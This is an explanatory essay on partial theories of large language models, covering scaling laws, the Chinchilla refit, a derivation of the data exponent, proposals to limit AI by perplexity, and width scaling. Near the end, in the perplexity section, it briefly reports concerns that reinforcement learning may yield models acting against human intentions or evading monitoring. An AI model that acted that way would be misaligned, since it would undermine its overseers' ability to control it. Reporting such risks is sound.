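# Local theories of neural networks: can partial explanations at different scales stand in for a complete theory of large language models?

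## What a local theory is, and why there is no complete theory of language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Their builders know exactly what arithmetic a model performs and what procedure trained it, but nobody can work out from this what a finished model will contain or how it will behave. Researchers instead have a collection of narrower theories, including one that predicts how far a model's error will fall as the model grows and another that explains how a small network adds two numbers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls some of these "local theories". Nobody knows how much local theories can do without a complete theory, or whether they could ever be combined into one.

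### How training produces a model

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple operations that turns the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. The network's parameters, or weights, are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Large models have billions or trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations, the values that the network's internal units take as it processes a text, change with every prompt.

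Nobody chooses the parameters by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them so as to reduce a single number, the loss. For an LLM the loss is the average surprise at the token that really came next, where surprise means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

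Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters and $x_t$ for the $t$-th of $N$ tokens. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model assigned the correct token a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if it assigned 1/100.

The adjustment itself is gradient descent. At step $k$ the training program computes

$$\theta^{(k+1)} = \theta^{(k)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(k)})$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The multiplier $\eta$, called the learning rate, is a hyperparameter, which is a setting that the trainer chooses and the model does not learn. In practice, trainers estimate the gradient from one batch of text at a time and use refined versions of this rule, called optimisers.

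Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies this procedure to an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and makes the same kind of update, but it uses a smaller, chosen set of examples or changes the objective to reward good answers. This turns a predictor of text into something more like an assistant.

### Why known equations have not given a theory

Simon and colleagues characterise any neural network by four ingredients: the architecture (the chain of operations), the data, the task that the loss measures, and the learning rule with its random starting values and hyperparameters. All four are explicit. An experimenter can also record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, which is more than researchers can measure in most sciences. They argue that the obstacle to a complete theory is the system's complexity rather than its opacity.

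*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary on their paper, points out that this reverses the usual order of discovery in physics. Physicists tend to find a limiting case first and the deeper law later, as they found Newton's laws before relativity. In deep learning, researchers know the deepest law, the update rule, from the start, but they lack the simpler laws that should follow from it at larger scales.

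Deriving them is hard because there are billions of parameters, and the update to each one depends on the current values of the others, so nobody can solve for the parameters one at a time. The dynamics are also nonlinear, so doubling a cause need not double its effect. In addition, the model learns the patterns in human text, and no one has a compact description of those patterns, even though anyone with access can read any document in the training set. Training runs the equations forward, but each run takes the full computation of training, produces only one model, and doesn't show what a different dataset would have produced.

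Classical learning theory cannot account for how well neural networks perform. It offered guarantees for simple models whose loss has, roughly speaking, a single minimum. Neural networks have far more complicated loss surfaces and often more parameters than they need to fit their data.

The claim that nothing is hidden needs qualifying. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the weights and training data of many leading systems are not available outside the companies that made them. Outsiders therefore often have to test a theory on small or openly published models, or study behaviour alone.

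Even a researcher with every parameter and activation in hand has little hope of using them to predict the response to a new prompt, as Quanta Magazine observes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds current methods far from explaining all that LLMs do. Researchers disagree widely about how much remains to be explained. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* calls this a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of top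 models' inner workings below 0.01%. Understanding has no agreed unit, so Hilton's figure is probably best read as "almost none". Even if Cammarata is right, someone would still have to show how the neurons together produce a given answer and why training formed them.

A complete theory would have to start from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule and derive, without running the training, how the loss changes, what internal machinery forms, and how the model behaves, including on prompts nobody has tried. It would also have to predict how each of these would change if one of the ingredients changed. Hardly anyone is attempting this in full. Simon and colleagues themselves compare a theory of everything about a network to a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be too big to use.

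### What makes a theory local

The phrase "local theories" comes up in their reply to a sceptic. The objection is that the objects theorists can analyse are primitive next to an LLM, so an understanding of large models from first principles is too much to ask. Simon and colleagues concede that building up to LLMs will take considerable time. In the near term they hope for something smaller, an understanding of some building blocks that is useful before anyone can explain the whole. They give four examples:

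- scaling laws, which relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data and computation;
- mathematical rules for resetting hyperparameters as a network gets bigger;
- methods of data attribution, which trace a model's output back to training examples by way of a simplified, "kernel" version of the network;
- optimisers whose design came from theory.

The passage gives four examples of local theories but no definition. A definition that fits them is that a local theory explains or predicts one part of a model's training, internals or behaviour, within stated conditions, without explaining the whole model. All four examples concern training or its data, but the idea applies more widely. *Quick Paper Review*, a review of the paper on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases the passage as describing theories that "explain parts of behavior at different scales". On that reading, an account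 of one circuit inside a network qualifies, and so does a theory of when a model will state falsehoods.

The philosopher James Woodward has argued that a theory can explain things well even with many conditions attached. For Woodward (2000), what matters is that an explanatory generalisation stays stable under some range of changes, which it can do even if it has exceptions or holds only within a limited region of space and time. Under Hooke's law, for example, a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it until someone pulls too hard. Engineers rely on the law without deriving it from the atoms of the metal, but it would be much less useful if nobody knew where it stopped working. The stated conditions are therefore part of a local theory's content, and leaving them out weakens the theory.

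Simon and colleagues also make a separate claim, that finding the right *basic objects* of a science helps people ask sensible applied questions long before a full theory exists. Their examples are atoms, which underlie virtually all other basic science, and electromagnetism, which made possible optical and radiological tools in many applied fields. Another example is chemistry, where chemists balanced reactions in terms of atoms for a century before quantum mechanics explained why atoms bond. The benefit in these cases comes from a good vocabulary rather than any particular prediction. *thoughts on learning mechanics* illustrates this with Newton's second law, which is informative about the world because force, mass and acceleration each mean something independently of the equation.

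This second claim is still mostly a hope for neural networks. Neurons are the obvious candidates for basic objects, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often don't match any clear function. The favoured replacement is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. Simon and colleagues list defining features formally among the field's open problems.

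### A stage on the way, or the lasting form of the science?

Simon and colleagues see local theories as early pieces of a single science they call *learning mechanics*, a mathematical theory of training that predicts aggregate quantities, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. The first requirement matters most here. Theorists may make interim assumptions about weights or dynamics, but must eventually derive them from a first-principles description of training, even if the resulting rules already work.

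Yufa Zhou (2025), in *AI Theory*, expects the patchwork of local theories to last. Zhou argues that language models, image generators and tool-using agents are different systems with different bottlenecks. Techniques that characterise small models work less well on huge ones, while statistical methods that capture the trends miss the mechanisms. Different goals, such as efficiency, interpretability and safety, also call for different abstractions.

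Zhou's main analogies come from engineering. Aircraft designers compute lift and drag with aerodynamics and have no use for quantum electrodynamics, although it is the deeper theory. Structural engineers go further. To find the sideways force that a building must withstand in an earthquake, they may use a formula of this type:

$$F = \frac{0.44\,S}{q}\,W,\qquad q = \frac{R}{I} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{T}{6}\right)^{0.8}$$

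$F$ is the force, $W$ is the building's weight, and $S$, $R$, $I$ and $T$ are factors that a building code defines for seismic intensity, response modification, the building's importance and its period of vibration. With typical values, $F$ is about $0.06W$, so a 10,000-tonne building must resist a sideways force equal to the weight of 600 tonnes. The formula is inelegant, but decades of practice have validated it for ordinary structures. Zhou expects formulas of this kind to remain in use in AI even if someone finds a grand theory.

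The two analogies support different conclusions. Aerodynamics is local, but it rests on fluid mechanics, and physicists understand why a wing's designer can ignore individual molecules. The earthquake formula is credible because it has a long record with buildings that resemble one another. A local theory of LLMs may have neither kind of support, since the systems are only a few years old and keep changing.

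The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. One finding that would change Zhou's mind is a single law of training dynamics that holds regardless of optimiser, data and architecture and predicts mechanisms as well as trends. Learning mechanics could achieve much of what its proponents want, by describing averages and stating its limits openly, without finding such a law. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether different systems have enough in common for one theory to cover them. Simon and colleagues have some evidence that they do. Diffusion models, a type of image generator, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise even when their architectures differ. Networks trained on text and networks trained on images also develop more similar internal representations as they improve. This counts only somewhat against Zhou's first argument, because Simon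 and colleagues add that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Another objection holds that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a microscopic theory is too detailed to capture it. Simon and colleagues answer by dividing the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology. The physics is learning mechanics. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the features inside a trained network and the circuits, or sets of connected components, that compute with them. The psychology covers the model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect all three to be necessary, because a quantitative mechanics is too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. They illustrate this with the difficulty of writing a formula that tells cats from dogs using a photograph's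 pixel values, a difficulty that led people to invent deep learning.

In a footnote they compare this division with the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to analyse any information-processing system. The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level is the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level is the physical parts that carry them out. For a cash register, these are addition, the procedure of adding digits and carrying, and the gears or chips. Psychology then corresponds to the computational level, biology to the algorithmic level, and physics to the implementation level.

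An analysis at the computational level is also a local theory, and it can yield predictions without any knowledge of the model's internals. An LLM is trained to predict likely text, so it should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. Ku and colleagues describe tests that support this prediction. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. The number 30 presumably appears more often in ordinary writing.

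However, the match with Marr is rough. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the level of implementation, whereas the footnote would place them at the level of algorithms. Ku and colleagues also start their computational level from the training objective, which Simon and colleagues treat as part of the physics. Marr's scheme describes a working system, while learning mechanics is about how such a system develops. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that applying the levels to a trained network is trivial until someone interprets its internals. Without that step, the "representations" are just vectors and the "algorithm" is just the network's arithmetic, as in every network.

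So the levels are more useful as labels for kinds of question than as a ranking. Williams and colleagues compare them to levels in biology, where a researcher can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither description is more real, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to do.

### What counts as explaining

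People who say that a theory "explains" a model may mean different things. Sometimes they mean that it predicts a quantity, as the earthquake formula and scaling laws do. But a theory can predict something without identifying its cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up will not prevent the storm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that describe a network's actual causal structure from those that may give useful rules of thumb but have little basis in reality.

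Others use "theory" to mean a description of a mechanism, which is the parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. Biologists mostly explain things this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that philosophers who emphasise mechanisms play down the role of laws, partly because the life sciences seem to have few of them.

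A third, practical meaning is that someone can use the theory to work out what to change to get a different result. Woodward (1997) holds that explanatory relations must support such interventions, at least in principle, and Williams and colleagues regard this as a key virtue of mechanisms. In LLMs, explanation and intervention are less reliably connected. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can have strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, yet sometimes change the model's knowledge of it by altering another part. Conversely, developers often use fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour without knowing which mechanisms they have changed.

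A complete theory would explain in all three ways. A local theory may explain in only one, so four narrower questions are more useful than simply asking whether it is true. Does it predict a number, a mechanism, or the effect of a change? Where does it hold, and does anyone know where it stops holding? How well does it fit real LLMs, given that theorists often work with small or simplified networks? What does it leave out? For example, a formula could predict a model's average loss to three decimal places without helping anyone find out whether the model will lie.

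## Scaling laws: predicting the loss from model size and data

Before a company trains a large language model, it must choose the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and a full-size run costs too much to repeat. Scaling laws are formulas that help with this decision. Researchers train many smaller models, measure their losses on text held out from training, and fit a curve to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet.

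The usual formula is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

$E$ is the loss that would remain if the model and its training data were both infinitely large. Some loss must remain because text is partly unpredictable. Many words can follow "she opened the", and no model can be certain which one the writer chose. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Both are power laws, so multiplying $N$ or $D$ by ten always shrinks its term by the same factor. If $\alpha$ is 0.34, a tenfold increase in $N$ cuts the second term by 54%, whether the model grows from a million parameters to ten million or from a billion to ten billion. A power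 law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers can extrapolate it by extending the line past the last data point.

Because the loss is a sum of these terms, a bigger model cannot fully make up for a shortage of text. If $N$ grows while $D$ stays the same, the loss falls toward $E + B/D^{\beta}$ but never below it. Researchers call this the data-limited regime.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a correction

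In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls as a power law in model size and data over many orders of magnitude. They also worked out how to divide a computing budget between the two. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget more parameters mean fewer tokens. They estimated that the best $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$, so a developer with ten times the computation should use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

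Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in 2022. From more than 400 training runs they concluded that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, which at the time meant some 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same amount of computation. The same paper popularised the formula above. Its constants give this prediction for Chinchilla:

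$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower the loss by 0.018, while doubling its training text would lower it by 0.029 and require the same amount of computation. By these figures, Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, which is odd because its makers had chosen its size to be about the best for the available computation.

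In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit, using data points they recovered from a graph in the 2022 paper. They got different constants and found the original error bars implausibly narrow. Such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably used fewer than 500.

| | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Chinchilla | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
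|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.80 |
| 2024 re-fit | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | 1.97 | 1.88 |

With the new constants, the oddity disappears, since doubling either the model size or the data would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.017. The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their predictions differ beyond that scale. The 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.80 for the larger model in the last column, while under the 2024 constants no model of any size can have a loss below 1.82.

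### Where the law holds

This weakness of extrapolation is general. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 training runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss $E$ varied greatly. How $E$ is estimated can change a practical decision. When the team compared two versions of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all LLMs, one version was better at every size they trained. The fitted curves crossed at some larger size, beyond which the other version was predicted to be better, if each version had its own $E$, but not if both shared one.

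The law also requires that $L(N,D)$ be the loss of a *well-tuned* model, one whose trainer has found good values for the learning rate and other hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of random settings at each model size and kept the best. They saw no law with 4 settings per size and could not estimate one reliably with 16. The law was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. About 8% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

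Careless tuning of small models also helps explain why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams gave opposite advice. Later researchers traced the disagreement to this tuning, to how long each team warmed up the learning rate, and to whether each team counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Lourie and colleagues find that whether these parameters are counted matters little once the models are tuned thoroughly.

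### Why more text helps by a power law

None of this explains why the loss follows a power law, or why $\beta$ has the value it does. For a new dataset, researchers have to train a new set of models and fit the constants again. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including some that start from discrete skills or from the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) come closest to explaining scaling on real text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, they predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of the text.

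Their idea is that a model with little training data can use only the last few tokens. The relation between tokens weakens as they get further apart, and a weak relation is hard to tell from coincidence, so a model needs a lot of text to learn one. More data therefore lets the model use tokens from further back.

The derivation starts with correlations. For every pair of tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$ in the vocabulary, let

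$$C_{\mu\nu}(n) = P(\mu \text{ and, } n \text{ tokens later, } \nu) - P(\mu)\,P(\nu)$$

This is zero if seeing $\mu$ reveals nothing about whether $\nu$ will come $n$ tokens later. The values for all pairs form a matrix, and its largest singular value, $\lVert C(n)\rVert$, measures the strongest relation at distance $n$. In real text it decays roughly as a power law, $\lVert C(n)\rVert \propto n^{-\kappa}$. (Cagnetta and colleagues write $\beta$ for this exponent, but $\beta$ already stands for the data exponent in the scaling law.)

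Next comes the noise. Anyone who estimates these probabilities from $D$ tokens will be off by about $1/\sqrt{D}$, for the same reason that a poll needs four times as many respondents to be twice as precise. A relation is detectable only while it is stronger than the noise, that is, up to the distance $n^*$ at which the two are equal:

$$(n^*)^{-\kappa} = D^{-1/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^* = D^{1/(2\kappa)}$$

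Call $n^*$ the model's horizon. If $\kappa$ is 0.88, ten times as much text makes the horizon 3.7 times longer.

The remaining step is to find out how much a longer horizon is worth. Let $H_n$ be the average surprise of an ideal predictor that sees only the previous $n$ tokens. This is the conditional entropy of the next token. It falls as $n$ grows, because context helps, but each extra token of context helps less. Cagnetta and colleagues take this decline to be a power law too, $H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$, where $H_\infty$ is the surprise that remains with unlimited context. If the model makes nearly perfect use of everything within its horizon, its loss is about $H_{n^*}$, and substituting the formula for $n^*$ gives

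$$L(D) - H_\infty \;\propto\; (n^*)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{\gamma}{2\kappa}$$

Neither $\gamma$ nor $\kappa$ is a property of the network. The theory has no constants to fit to the learning curve it is supposed to predict, which is unusual in this field.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on varying amounts of this text.

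| | $\gamma$ (entropy) | $\kappa$ (correlations) | Predicted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The theory predicts that ten times as much text should remove 35% of the reducible loss on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. To compare this with the trained models, the team fitted exponents to the early part of the measured learning curve and calculated 95% confidence intervals. These intervals overlapped with the predicted range for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and for fits to all 8 points on WikiText. This overlap is decent evidence, but the WikiText test is lenient because the predicted exponent ranges from 0.116 to 0.166.

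A second, more demanding test looks at how the loss at each context length $n$ falls with data. These curves look quite different because a model needs more text before long contexts become useful. The theory predicts that dividing the amount of data by $n^{2\kappa}$ and multiplying the loss by $n^{\gamma}$ will turn them all into the same curve. This holds to a good approximation, and for the GPT-2-style models the match gets visibly worse with values of $\kappa$ outside the measured range. One exception is the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves line up best with a $\kappa$ of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this difference.

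The prediction depends on training more than the formula suggests. Almost every long context occurs only once, so nobody can measure $H_n$ by counting. The team instead estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of the transformers that had seen the most text. This would be circular if $\gamma$ depended on the type of model, so they repeated the measurement with other types, including one that isn't a neural network, and got consistent results. In practice, using the theory takes one good training run and some counting instead of a series of runs.

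It also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the leftover loss fell faster than the overall learning curve. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for the kernel methods that earlier theories relied on.

The theory covers only one of the scaling law's five constants. It leaves out $A$, $B$ and $\alpha$, so it doesn't describe the effect of model size and can't be used to decide how to divide a budget between parameters and text. The horizons in these experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText the correlations already decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the team used only the rate at shorter distances. If larger datasets behave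 similarly, $\beta$ would change as the horizon grew, and a single exponent would no longer fit. Chinchilla trained on different text, so its fitted exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 don't count against the theory, though they are well above both predictions. Measuring $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ on that kind of text would be an obvious next test.

### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

People usually care about the loss because they want to know whether a model will be able to write a working program or answer a medical question. Much of the research on this uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens.

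Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how well the loss predicts scores on tests of ability by reanalysing results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 tasks. For each task they asked whether scores improved in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, since only then could someone extrapolate from small models to large ones. Scores did so for 18 tasks (39%). In the other 28, as the loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

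The best-known case is the emergent ability, where small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Sometimes the scoring method creates the jump. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%. The chance of a fully correct answer then goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Giving partial credit would show steady progress. However, Lourie and colleagues point out that changing the metric does not remove every jump.

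On multiple-choice tests, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model assigns 30% probability to the right answer and 25% to the most likely wrong option, so it gets the question right. If further training raises these to 40% and 45%, the loss on that question improves, but the model now gets it wrong.

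The text researchers use to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions within a conversation. The RedPajama models did better when the two had equal loss on web text, but the C4 models did better when they had equal loss on computer code. The team also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that one task had an erratic trend in the first group's results but a clean trend in the second's.

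The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and models and could differ for others. Some of the failures may come from the experiments. For instance, one group's results showed no trend on a reading test called BoolQ only because their models' losses were too similar, and the trend appeared over a wider range of losses. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predict scores directly from training compute, without using the loss, and find that a simple power law fits the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed.

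In 2026 Lourie and a partly different team made a more hopeful claim, that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity. This is compatible with the earlier result. Suppose a model's score on some task is a function of its loss, and the function has a sudden jump. Nobody could then predict a large model's score from the scores of small ones, but any two models with the same loss would still get the same score. A developer who only wants the best model for the money could choose the design that reaches a given loss at the lowest cost, without knowing which abilities come with it. Tasks with scattered scores fit this account less well, although some of the scatter may come from differences in training data.

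Lourie and colleagues take most of their evidence for the claim from a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that the correspondence held across changes in size, hyperparameters, architecture and even the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. In their own work they assume the correspondence and add one small check. For several easy tests, such as primary-school science questions, they plotted the scores of their two kinds of transformer against the loss, and all the points fell on a common trend. Models this small can't do much else, so the check doesn't extend to programming or advanced mathematics. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the training data breaks the correspondence, and changing the data is one of the main ways developers improve their models.

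### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and go past each limit only when they understand their models' behaviour well enough. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to compress a huge body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a good predictor can give likely text a short code. For example, a model with a loss of 1.94 can store text in about 2.8 bits per token. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this general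 kind, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

To support the proposal, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on held-out code from its own software. It falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to under 0.8 for the newest models, and most of the fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

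The published figures are not enough to explain this acceleration with a scaling law, because a scaling law relates the loss to parameters and tokens, while OpenAI's graph relates it to dates. OpenAI may have moved further along the same curve by spending more on training, or it may have used better methods that put it on a lower curve with different constants. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with computation on the horizontal axis, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

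A more serious limitation is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

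Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, made this the first of three objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss and score 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), notes that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

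Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing their training to make a model's measured loss worse without making the model less able. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*: a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some real words a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their figures. If one company's tokens are on average 25% longer than another's, its loss per token will be about 25% higher for an equally good model. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the loss per character, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

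The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Besides the loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

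Ivanov has estimated how much a limit would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its release date and its log-perplexity before later training. At the same perplexity, models scored 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points per year, so about 52% of the pace of progress would have continued with perplexity frozen (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The results changed little whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other material, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's graph uses only code.

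These results are consistent with the finding that equal perplexity means equal capability, because that finding is about models with the same pretraining data. Ivanov's models came from different developers and had also gone through reinforcement learning. An industry-wide cap would apply to models that differ in the same ways. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the estimate carries over to the leading companies' closed models, but is unsure that it does. The 19 models come from a period when developers were also free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would probably spend more on everything else, and progress at fixed perplexity could then be faster than 52%.

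## Width scaling: tuning a small model to set up a large one

A scaling law predicts the loss of a well-tuned model, but trainers still have to find the settings, such as the learning rate, that tune it well. Trying dozens of learning rates on a large model is too expensive, so they would like to reuse the settings that worked on a small one, but this usually fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier at widths (units per hidden layer) from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over this range. The narrowest network's best rate worked very badly on the widest one and could make its training diverge.

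The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules for rescaling the learning rate and the initial weights as a network gets wider. If the rules work, the best settings stay the same apart from the rescaling, so a trainer can tune a small "proxy" model and copy its settings to the large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. The theory predicts the effect of a change in width but not the best learning rate itself, so the trainer must still find that by trial on the proxy.

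### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Theorists derive the rules by studying what happens as the width $n$ goes to infinity. They can then describe the units as a population without tracking each one, as physicists do with the molecules of a gas. This description can still be informative about a network of finite width.

There are two different limits, and the size of the output weights selects between them. Suppose the last layer multiplies each of the $n$ hidden units by an output weight and adds up the results, and training needs to change this output by about 1. Let each unit shift by a small amount $\delta$ in whichever direction helps. If the output weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the output changes by

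$$n \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \delta = \sqrt{n}\,\delta$$

so a shift of $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough. With 10,000 units, each one moves by only 0.01. In an infinitely wide network the units don't move at all, yet the output still changes. This is *lazy* training. If the output weights instead have size $1/n$, the same sum gives $\delta$, and every unit has to move by about 1 however wide the network is. This is *rich* training, in which hidden units change to respond to useful properties of the input.

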